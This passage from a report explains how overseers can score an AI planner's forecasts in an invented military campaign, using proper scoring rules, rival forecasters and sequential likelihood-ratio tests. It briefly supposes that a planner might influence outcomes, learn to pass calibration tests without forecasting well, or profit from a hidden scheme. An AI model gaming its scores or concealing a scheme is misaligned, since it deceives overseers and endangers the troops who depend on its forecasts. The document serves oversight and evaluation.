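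Bad luck is possible but not very plausible. If each setback had a 20% chance and they were unrelated, nine or more would happen in about one in a hundred campaigns. That many would be much less surprising if several had a common cause.

Now suppose the true probability of every setback was 45%. The planner's expected Brier score is then (0.20 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.31, the same as its actual score. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would still have an expected score of 0.2475, because events with a probability near 50% are the hardest to forecast. The planner's score was 0.15 worse than its forecasts implied, with 0.0625 of that due to its forecasting error and 0.0875 due to the setbacks being harder to predict than the forecasts suggested.

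Even the 0.0625 may not be the planner's fault. If the enemy had secretly moved rocket artillery into the valley before phase one, 20% might have been a sensible estimate for anyone who didn't know about it. To find out, the overseers would need to compare the planner's score with that of another forecaster who had the same information.

Comparing scores from different campaigns is also risky because their questions may differ in difficulty. A planner that correctly gives 50% to evenly balanced events has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One that gives 25% to events with a true chance of 10% has an expected score of 0.11, although it is the worse forecaster. Hoessly also warns that a score of exactly 0 may indicate a serious error rather than a perfect model. In the valley, it might mean that the planner had found a way to influence the answers.

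Checking calibration alone would not get around these problems, and a planner can learn to pass calibration tests without forecasting well.

### Impossible events and rare disasters

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both widely used. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would do best under either score in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

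*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives an example that matters for war. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better Brier score on average.

If two out of twenty positions fall, forecasting 0% for every position gives a mean Brier score of 0.10, while forecasting 25% gives 0.11. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favors the 0% forecast. The logarithmic score favors the 25% forecast, which gets a total penalty of about 7.95, while the 0% forecast gets an infinite penalty as soon as one position falls. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

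That conclusion rests on intuition, as Jewson admits, but the intuition seems right for a commander. A commander given a forecast of 25% may keep too many troops in reserve, but one given a forecast of 0% has no reason to keep any.

The difference is largest for rare events. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives the expected penalty for a small error in a forecast. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the same whatever the true probability *p*. Under the logarithmic score, it is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which becomes very large near 0% and 100%. On average, the logarithmic penalty for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 2% is about 20 times the penalty for forecasting 49% when it is 50%. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, so a planner could put the chance of losing the whole brigade at 1% instead of 2% and hardly affect its score.

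The logarithmic score punishes confident errors severely, which is a drawback in a campaign with only twenty questions and unreliable reports. If the planner gives a setback a 1% chance and someone wrongly records that it happened, the penalty for that forecast rises from 0.01 to 4.6, nearly half the total expected for the entire campaign. If the forecast was 0%, the same wrong entry would make the total penalty infinite.

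*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts around the world. Each forecast was a limited number of simulated death tolls, so a team would often have given zero probability to the exact number that occurred. The ordinary logarithmic score would then have been infinite, so the organisers grouped the totals into 11 ranges and added one imaginary result to each range, which capped the penalty at about 6.9.

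For the yes-or-no questions in the valley, a simpler fix is to allow only forecasts from 1% to 99%. A planner that believes 0.1% then has to say 1%, but this adds less than 0.01 to its expected score. With that limit, the logarithmic score seems the better main rule for the campaign, and the overseers can also report the Brier score, which is easier to explain. They should choose the rule before phase one, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

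### Scoring casualties and ground

A forecast that gives only an average can leave out the outcome that matters most. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the VIEWS challenge, gives the example of a forecast that averages ten deaths next month but includes a small chance of 1,000. A government would want to know both the average and that small chance. The challenge therefore asked for probability distributions and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as its main measure.

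Hegre and colleagues illustrate CRPS with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120 deaths.

| Actual deaths | CRPS of forecast A | CRPS of forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 × 0.1² = 1.01 | 120 × 0.5² = 30 |
| 101 | 101 × 0.9² = 81.81 | 120 × 0.5² = 30 |
| Average of the two | 41.41 | 30 |

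B does better on average, even though A gave a 10% chance to exactly 101 deaths and B gave it no chance. The ordinary logarithmic score would give B an infinite penalty for the 101 deaths. Hegre and colleagues cite a critic who considers it unfortunate that probability placed far from the actual number can affect CRPS so much, and they also report a version of the logarithmic score.

For casualties, though, the overseers usually want to give credit for a near miss, because a field hospital that prepares for 120 wounded can cope with 101. The same is true for ground if they measure it on a scale, such as kilometres of valley road held at the end of a phase.

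### What yes-or-no scores can miss

Suppose two planners each give a 90% chance of 50 casualties in phase three. One puts the other 10% on 200 casualties and the other puts it on 1,000. The campaign's question is whether casualties will exceed 150, so both planners answer 10%. If there are 50 casualties, both get a Brier score of 0.01. But their CRPS values are 1.5 and 9.5, because the second planner's worst case was much further from the actual count.

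*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that this kind of difference can reverse the ranking of AI models. The researchers tested language models on a benchmark from their companion paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). The benchmark uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, collect money and fight. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give the model a written report on it. The model then forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270.

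Some questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a treasury will be larger than it was at turn 60. Matching questions ask for the amount, and the model gives its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Simple errors in reading the report don't seem to explain bad forecasts, since the models that Lee and colleagues checked made almost no mistakes on questions about its contents.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared this with their ranking as forecasters. The rank correlation between the two can run from −1 to +1 and is positive when more capable models forecast better. On the yes-or-no questions, scored with the Brier score, it was +0.45. For distributions scored with CRPS, it was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead but −0.42 at 210 turns ahead, meaning the more capable models tended to give worse distributions at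 long range. The −0.42 is based on 28 models and is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

The researchers also converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts for the four quantities that often shrank during a game: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. On these, the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under CRPS, so the format of the questions was not the cause. Territory is the closest of the four to anything in the valley, and its correlation at the longest range was −0.36, which could be chance.

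The error was in the upper tail. The more capable models extrapolated growth, which raised their 90th percentiles but barely changed their 10th percentiles. Outcomes should fall below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. At the longest range they did so only 61% of the time on average, though the more capable models came closer to 90%. Those models still scored worse because growth often stopped or reversed, and their upper estimates were then much too high.

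To find out what caused this, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial series of numbers. The correlation was −0.62 when the numbers grew like an epidemic and then fell, and +0.61 when they grew in a straight line and then dropped. A sudden fall alone was therefore not enough to cause the reversal, which seems to require accelerating growth before the fall.

The pattern also appeared in real data, with correlations of −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for American house prices and −0.59 for hyperinflation. The researchers picked those episodes because they knew the trend had broken, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs. Their measles data are better evidence of frequency because they cover every usable season in the United States from 1928 to 1962. The correlation for measles fell from +0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.42 at 16 weeks. Influenza, which grows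 less explosively, showed no reversal.

Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their COVID-19 forecasts but not their hyperinflation forecasts, even though they almost always identified the hyperinflation episodes when asked about them directly. In one forecast for Brazil, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

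Merrill and colleagues did not test war casualties. Casualties could behave similarly, rising faster and faster during an assault and then dropping when the enemy withdraws or the commander calls off the attack. But they cannot exceed the size of the brigade, so errors as large as the Brazilian ones are impossible. The more capable models also did better on short-range forecasts, and the campaign's phases last only six days. The game's opponents followed fixed rules, which Lee and colleagues consider a limitation, and stronger models have come out since the study.

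Scoring the planner's casualty distributions with CRPS is still a reasonable precaution, because a planner with a good yes-or-no record may give unsound worst-case numbers. This matters most for longer-range forecasts, such as a day-one forecast of total casualties by day thirty. If the upper estimate is far too high, the commander may cancel an attack that would have worked. Merrill and colleagues likewise recommend a score that covers the tails, or yes-or-no questions at several high thresholds.

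The overseers can also compare the planner's upper estimates with past casualty counts. In February 2025, a similarly simple benchmark, built from past death tolls, was ahead of all the teams' models in the VIEWS challenge.

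## Choosing a rival forecaster

The planner gave each of the campaign's twenty possible setbacks a 20% chance, and nine of them happened. If the setbacks were independent, the probability of that exact record under its forecasts was 0.2⁹ × 0.8¹¹, or about 1 in 23 million. That low probability alone doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, because any exact record of these twenty events is improbable. Even the most likely record under the forecasts, with no setbacks at all, had only about a 1 in 87 chance.

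A low probability for the recorded outcomes counts against the planner only if another forecaster gave the same outcomes a higher probability. A likelihood ratio therefore needs a rival forecaster, an independent source of probabilities for the same questions. Comparison also makes cheating harder, because a forecaster who knows nothing can learn to pass many tests that score one forecaster at a time but will usually lose to an informed rival.

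### Same questions, same hour

The rival must seal its forecasts when the planner does. A rival who writes them afterwards can give 100% to everything that happened and beat any honest planner. Even a few days' delay can distort the comparison. Suppose the rival answers the bridge question on day three, after drones have spotted enemy troops massing nearby, and says 90% instead of 40%. The loss of the bridge then counts against the planner by a factor of 9 instead of 4, only because the rival had three more days of news.

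*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, gives a rough idea of how much such a delay affects accuracy. It uses data from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of AI and human forecasters. On 3,175 questions from prediction markets, the market price had a Brier score of 0.0843 ten days before the forecasts were due and 0.0767 on the due date. Published comparisons do not always use forecasts from the same date. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities from experts, an online community and three AI forecasters side by side, but warns that their dates and coverage differ.

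The rival should get the same intelligence reports as the planner. It also needs the brigade's orders, because it can't sensibly forecast what will happen to a bridge without knowing how many soldiers will guard it. It should not see the planner's probabilities or its reasons.

ForecastBench shows how strongly seeing a number can influence a forecast. On market questions, it gives forecasters a recent market price. Dominus tested 527 of these forecasters and found that 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by submitting that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored demonstrably better. The human experts saw the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If the rival in the valley example saw the planner's 10% forecast for losing the bridge and settled on 15%, the loss would count against the planner by a factor of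 only 1.5.

### The candidates

| Rival | What it knows | Independence from the planner | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical base rates | How often similar events happened in earlier battles | High, since nobody in the campaign can influence them | The earlier battles may not resemble this one |
| Combat model | Weapon ranges, movement, supply and rates of loss | Low if the planner tested its plan in the same model | It copes badly with human decisions |
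| Staff officers | The ground, the units and secret intelligence | Doubtful if they work with the planner every day | They may defer to the planner, or want it to fail |
| Panel of skilled forecasters | How to weigh evidence and use probabilities | High if they work outside the chain of command | They are slow and may lack secret intelligence |
| Separate AI forecaster | A vast amount of text, plus any reports it receives | Low if it shares the planner's underlying model or data | It may repeat the planner's mistakes |
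| Mixture | Whatever its members know | Depends on the members | Bad members drag down good ones |

A base rate is the rival forecast that takes the least work to produce. If the enemy took 30 of 100 defended bridges in comparable battles, the forecast is 30%. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable, because the rate might be 60% for thinly guarded bridges and 15% for bridges with artillery support. The overseers should choose the set of past cases before they see the planner's forecasts. Otherwise, they could pick whichever set makes the planner look good or bad.

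A simple statistical model can go a little further by taking recent events into account. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared one with two older language models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 660 test cases from 22 countries. Each model predicted whether deaths in a country's armed conflict would rise above 130% of their recent level. The statistical model was a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and used eleven measures of recent violence without the country's name.

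Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that proved right with the share of escalations that the forecaster caught. Higher scores are better. The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. Answering "yes" every time would also score 0.333. In seven conflicts that get little English-language news coverage, such as those in Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases, and the regression only tied with it, at 0.400 to 0.403. In four heavily covered countries, GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases and missed all five escalations.

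The comparison was uneven because the language models got only the country's name and the dates. When Nemkova added three months of event counts, their overall scores fell further, to 0.252 and 0.168, but the regression still had more detailed data. F1 also ignores probabilities and can reward a forecaster for raising the alarm every time, so it is not a proper score.

In a related study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models fuller evidence and also reported a proper score. They used 310 cases from five wars, and 21% of the cases escalated. They tried several ways of making Llama reconsider its first answer, and its F1 ranged from 0.278 to 0.379. But after they recalibrated its confidence, every version had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. Forecasting a 21% chance of escalation every time would have scored 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166, so by that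 measure the model added practically nothing to the base rate. Newer models may well do better, but the overseers should check that any rival they consider can beat a base rate.

Staff can run a combat model a thousand times and count how often the bridge falls. But few combat models have been properly validated, as Probasco and colleagues noted, and prewar estimates of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War proved far too high. Combat models are probably most useful for questions that depend on physical limits, such as how many guns can still fire after six days.

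### Officers who keep score

Staff officers know things that no outsider does, such as which company commander is exhausted. The best evidence on whether an official body can also produce good numerical forecasts and score them comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts worked for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat of the Privy Council Office, according to the data set of the same name (2026). The secretariat is a civilian body that supports the prime minister and is not part of the defence ministry, but it faces many of the same pressures.

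Its analysts did very well. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, while a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. 94% of the analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

The analysts were also underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points on average. They reduced this to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by turning 75% into 90% and 10% into 0%. A similar adjustment could help staff officers too, if their forecasts stay within the campaign's limits of 1% and 99%.

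These results may overstate the analysts' accuracy somewhat, because the analysts made the forecasts in their own reports and didn't have to answer anyone else's questions. About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough. When Mandel and Barnes included these with partial credit, the mean score rose to 0.090, which is still good. Many of the forecasts also looked months ahead, unlike those for the valley.

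An official body can keep such records, but few do. Mandel and Barnes say that analysts seldom use numbers, that agencies don't routinely track outcomes, and that some people may worry about what a scorecard would reveal. Mandel and Irwin found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy.

For the campaign, the rival forecaster's independence is a bigger worry than its skill. Officers on the brigade's staff have read the planner's explanations and may have helped persuade the commander to accept the plan. Officers from a neighbouring division would know less about the valley, but they would have less reason to defend the plan. They should not also judge how the forecast questions turned out.

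### Skilled people and AI forecasters

Research on skilled forecasters rests on large tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), for example, describes one that collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people on 199 events. But a panel of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, as the blogger Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). The cost hardly matters in a war, but when each phase lasts six days, a panel is too slow unless its members have security clearance and are already on call.

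A separate AI forecaster can answer in minutes, and the best ones now do about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary political and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best system, from Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so there was no good reason to reject equality. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

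The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical method it uses to adjust for the time since then becomes less reliable with age. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection, and adds that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. On market questions, the human baseline consists of 39 people's forecasts from a single day, and Dominus counted only 57 questions that had settled by August 2026. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

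Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters compete against AI systems each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in summer 2026.

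On Metaculus's usual scale, one point is a difference of 0.01 in the logarithmic score. Over twenty questions, an average lead of 0.26 points per question gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, while an average lead of 20 points gives about 55. If the planner and its rival are both as good as today's best forecasters and mostly agree, twenty questions are too few to distinguish them. The campaign's comparison can be informative only if their forecasts differ greatly, as with 10% and 40% for the bridge.

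An AI forecaster may also depend on market prices, and few people will be betting on the supply road in the valley. In ForecastBench's own tests of basic AI models, Dominus found a median score of 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. Specialised systems search for information and do better, but some of them may also rely on markets. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on American interest rate decisions after relying heavily on trackers of market expectations.

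### Forecasting an actual war

The closest test so far is a March 2026 study of the war on Iran by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 answered 42 questions across 11 dates. The researchers scored the models by subtracting the average absolute difference between the probability and the outcome from one, so higher is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.50. The models averaged 0.72 overall. They scored highest, at 0.79, on economics and logistics, such as gas prices and attacks on oil tankers. They scored 0.67 both on political signalling and on whether the war would draw in more countries or cross other thresholds.

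Absolute error is an improper score, and Li and colleagues concede that it can make bold answers look better than they are. They warn against using the numbers to rank the models. The gap between subjects is also hard to interpret, because the economic questions may have been easier. A forecaster who correctly gives 95% to near-certain events scores 0.905 on average by this measure, while one who correctly gives 70% to less certain events scores only 0.58. One economic question asked whether attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker could lead to significant volatility in oil prices. The samples were also small, with only nine economic questions and seven political ones.

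Still, the pattern is plausible, because physical limits leave fewer possibilities open than political choices do. The models' written answers also suggest it. When asked whether Britain would join the war, Gemini gave a much higher probability than GPT and Claude, apparently because British opposition politicians were demanding that it join. The other two gave more weight to Britain's withdrawal of its warships from the Gulf. In the valley, an AI rival may therefore be more reliable on whether trucks can use the supply road than on what the enemy's reserve brigade will decide.

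The study also gives a reason to doubt that AI models from different companies make independent mistakes. Before the first strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution. Their forecasts later moved towards a long war of attrition. An AI rival from another developer is better than a copy of the planner, but both may have learned the same errors from the same texts.

### Conditional questions

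The overseers also want a rival for their conditional questions, such as whether two enemy battalions will cross the river if the bridge falls. AI forecasters seem weaker on these. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts told him they expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. A new experiment was due to give a better measure within a few months, and no newer result seems to have appeared by early December.

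Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot on conditional forecasts in Freeciv, where researchers can return to a saved turn, change one thing and play on. They told Claude Opus 4.5 that a civilisation would become a republic and asked for new forecasts. These were much less accurate about the altered game than the forecasts the model had made without that information. A condition that altered nothing hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably misjudged what the change would do rather than being confused by the conditional wording. This was one pilot with a model that is now old.

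Nobody can replay a real campaign, so the forecast for the branch that didn't happen can't be checked. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) formalizes this limit. A combat model can simulate both cases, with the bridge lost and with it held, but the reliability of the results depends on the quality of the model.

An accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose the rival correctly gives a 70% chance of more than 60 casualties if the bridge falls. The bridge may fall because the enemy attacks in strength, and the same attack would cause heavy casualties even if the bridge held. So the commander can't conclude from the forecast alone that a stronger guard at the bridge would save lives.

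The consistency check on the planner's conditional forecasts is also useful for an AI rival, and it doesn't require outcomes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of related stock market events. They calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against those probabilities, which is nothing if the probabilities are consistent with each other. They found substantial inconsistency. It grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. The overseers can run a similar check before phase one and reject an AI rival whose answers contradict each other.

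### Combining rivals

The overseers of the invented campaign combine three of the candidates, since each candidate fails in a different way. The base rate gives a 30% chance that the bridge will be lost, a group of officers from the neighbouring division gives 35%, and an AI forecaster from another developer gives 55%. The rival's forecast is the average, 40%.

An average of several forecasts never has a worse Brier or logarithmic score than the mean of their individual scores. If the bridge falls, the three members' logarithmic scores are 1.20, 1.05 and 0.60 (lower is better), with a mean of 0.95, while the combined forecast scores 0.92. The combined forecast can still score worse than the best member, as it does here, and adding more members doesn't always help. Wilson found that in Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten best AI systems together trailed the professionals by 0.26 points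 per question, but a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08.

The overseers could instead give more weight to members with better records. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much a language model adds to forecasts already available from other sources, but cautions that past competence does not guarantee future reliability. At most sixteen questions will be settled before the last phase, so the overseers would have little evidence for adjusting the weights. Equal weights, fixed before phase one, seem safest.

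Some overseers may prefer to keep the three rivals separate, to see which one disagrees with the planner. If so, they shouldn't report only the rival that did best, because with enough rivals, one will beat even a perfect planner by luck. It would be better to multiply each rival's likelihood ratios together and average the three products. That average is at least a third of the largest product, so it will still be large if one rival does much better than the planner, even if the other two do badly.

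### When the planner is better than every rival

The planner may be the best forecaster available. Suppose it correctly gives each of twenty possible setbacks a 10% chance, while the rival gives each a 40% chance. In a typical campaign, two of them happen. As before, each setback that happens counts against the planner by a factor of 4, and each one that doesn't counts in its favour by a factor of 1.5. The combined ratio is 1.5¹⁸ / 4², or about 92 to 1 in the planner's favour.

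The overseers can then conclude that the setbacks were probably bad luck and that relying on the rival's forecasts would have been a mistake. A planner with a real but hidden scheme can benefit in the same way. If it gave an 85% chance of losing the bridge and the rival gave 40%, the loss would count in the planner's favor by a factor of about 2, even if nobody understood its reasons.

Beating a weak rival is much weaker evidence of the planner's accuracy than beating a strong one. Suppose each of 20 possible setbacks has a true chance of 30%, the planner says 20% and an overly optimistic rival says 5%. If six setbacks happen, as expected, the record favours the planner by about 370 to 1, although its probabilities are a third too low. The overseers should take that result as evidence that the rival forecasts poorly.

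The comparison also can't detect errors that both forecasters share. If both give a 10% chance of falling to positions that fall 45% of the time, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence total never changes. Base rates are therefore worth keeping in the mixture even if they are its least accurate member, because they don't depend on the reports and assumptions that might mislead the planner, the officers and the AI forecaster together.

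## Accumulating likelihood ratios from phase to phase

One lost bridge is weak evidence about which forecaster to believe, so the overseers need a way to combine all twenty results. The logarithmic score provides one. If the planner gave probability *p* to what happened and the rival gave it *r*, then

planner's score − rival's score = −ln *p* + ln *r* = ln(*r*/*p*).

The fraction *r*/*p* is the likelihood ratio against the planner. Summing the score differences amounts to multiplying these ratios, and their product is the evidence total. The total starts at 1, rises when the rival assigned a higher probability to what happened, and falls when the planner did.

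The planner gave each of the twenty possible setbacks a 20% chance. Suppose the rival gave each of them 40%. A setback then multiplies the evidence total by 40/20 = 2, and a setback that doesn't happen multiplies it by 60/80 = 0.75. Nine happened and eleven did not, so the final total is

2⁹ × 0.75¹¹ = 21.6.

The logarithmic scores lead to the same number. The planner's add up to 16.940 and the rival's to 13.866, a difference of 3.074, and e raised to that power is 21.6.

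Suppose the bridge was the only setback in phase one and each later phase had two. The total would then have developed like this:

| Phase | Setbacks out of four | Factor for the phase | Evidence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.25 | 21.6 |

After phase one the total slightly favours the planner, even though the bridge fell, because three other setbacks that were fairly likely according to the rival did not happen. No single setback changes the total by more than a factor of 2. The case against the planner comes from a steady excess of setbacks over several weeks, which staff might never notice if they argued about each one separately.

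With eight setbacks instead of nine, the total would be only 8.1, so one wrong entry in the record can change the result by a factor of 2.7.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each event provides separate evidence. This is reasonable between phases, because the planner makes new forecasts once it has the earlier results. But setbacks in the same phase may share a cause, and some deadlines overlap, so the combined ratio of 21.6 may be too high.

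### The total as a gambler's winnings

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) proposes testing a forecaster by betting against it at the odds its own probabilities imply. If the planner gives a setback a 20% chance, a ticket that pays 1 if the setback happens should cost 0.20, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't should cost 0.80. A sceptic who starts with 1 and follows the rival's forecast of 40% spends 0.40 on the first kind of ticket and 0.60 on the second. The sceptic then has 0.40/0.20 = 2 if the setback happens and 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 if it doesn't. These are the two likelihood ratios, so the evidence total is also what the sceptic would own after reinvesting everything in each new bet.

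If the planner's 20% is right, the sceptic's average capital after one bet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1,

so the sceptic can't expect to gain. Statisticians use the name "e-value" for any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, review the theory, most of which is recent. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis because fair odds rarely make anyone rich. If the rival's 40% is right, the sceptic's average capital after one bet is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.25.

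A greedier sceptic could bet everything on a setback each time. Each setback would then multiply the capital by 5, and if the rival is right, the average after one bet would be 2 instead of 1.25. But the sceptic would lose everything the first time a setback failed to happen, and would have only a 6% chance of surviving three bets. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to aim for the fastest average growth in the logarithm of the capital. Splitting the money in proportion to the rival's probabilities achieves this if the rival is right. The campaign's limits of 1% and 99% also ensure that this split never puts everything on one outcome, which matters because an evidence total that reaches zero can't recover.

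Shafer gives the example of a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day what to predict. A doubter starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster daily, never risking more than the current balance. If the doubter has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster, even though nobody planned the series of bets in advance. The doubter only has to declare each bet before the outcome, and sealing the rival's forecasts has the same effect.

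Shafer also explains why small results should be combined. Suppose a scientist tests twenty factors, each at the usual 5% level, and only the last gives a significant result. In betting terms, the scientist has staked $1 twenty times and won $20 once, for no net gain. But if the other nineteen experiments were all mildly promising, this conclusion ignores useful information, because twenty likelihood ratios slightly above 1 can have a large product.

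Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests judging the strength of such evidence on a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for a related purpose. A value below 3.2 is worth no more than a bare mention. Evidence is substantial up to 10, strong up to about 32, very strong up to 100 and decisive beyond that. The campaign's 21.6 is strong on this scale, and the 8.1 from one fewer setback is substantial. The labels are conventions, and Vovk adds that the test is valid only if someone records the outcomes in full, under rules fixed beforehand.

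### Looking after every phase

The overseers will want to check the total throughout the campaign, and they can do so without weakening the test. The reason is a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the planner's probabilities are right, then for any *c* of at least 1,

probability that the evidence total ever reaches *c* ≤ 1/*c*.

So if a planner's probabilities are right, its total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the campaign lasts or how often the overseers check.

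Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as the capital reaches 20. If the planner's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, so no stopping rule can raise the sceptic's average capital above 1. If the sceptic reaches 20 with probability *P*, the average is at least 20 × *P*, so *P* is at most 1/20.

For the campaign, the true figure is about 1.7%, even if the overseers update the total after every question. It is below 5% partly because there are only twenty questions, and partly because the total moves in jumps, so it usually overshoots 20 when it crosses that threshold.

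Ville's inequality holds however poor the rival's forecasts are. A poor rival usually loses money, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a planner with the right probabilities is still at most 5%. The overseers could replace the rival between phases, as long as the new one seals its forecasts before the next phase begins. They could also extend the campaign to a sixth phase and keep multiplying the likelihood ratios.

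Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because they fix the amount of data in advance and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the overseers instead counted setbacks, and condemned the planner whenever its forecasts implied a less than 5% chance of at least that many. This test would wrongly condemn a correct planner 3.2% of the time if they applied it once, after phase five, and 6.5% of the time if they applied it after every phase.

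The problem can be much worse with more data. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated pairs of forecasters that were equally accurate by Brier score and tested the difference in their scores at a nominal level of 5%. With 600 forecasts and three early looks, the test wrongly found a difference 12% of the time, and up to 15% in other versions. Ramdas and colleagues cite evidence that people do look early. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

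A test that lets overseers look at the results at any time is less likely to catch a bad planner. If the rival's 40% is right, overseers using the single count after phase five would condemn the planner 58% of the time. The evidence total ends at 20 or more only 40% of the time, and reaches 20 at some point 45% of the time. Henzi and Ziegel found the same weakness in their simulations, although e-values and ordinary tests mostly agreed when they applied both to ten years of rain forecasts at four airports. The lower detection rate seems acceptable for a campaign, since a test that the overseers can use only on day thirty comes too late to change the plan.

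The order of the setbacks matters too. If there had been three in phase one, two in each of the next two phases and one in each of the last two, the final total would still have been 21.6, but it would have reached 30.4 after phase three, twelve days earlier. The overseers could then say that if the planner's probabilities were right, the total had at most a 1 in 30 chance of ever getting that high. But once the total had fallen, they could not still treat 30.4 as the current evidence.

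### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald introduced the idea of checking a likelihood ratio after each observation. His sequential probability ratio test has an upper and a lower boundary. The tester rejects the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, accepts it if the ratio reaches the lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

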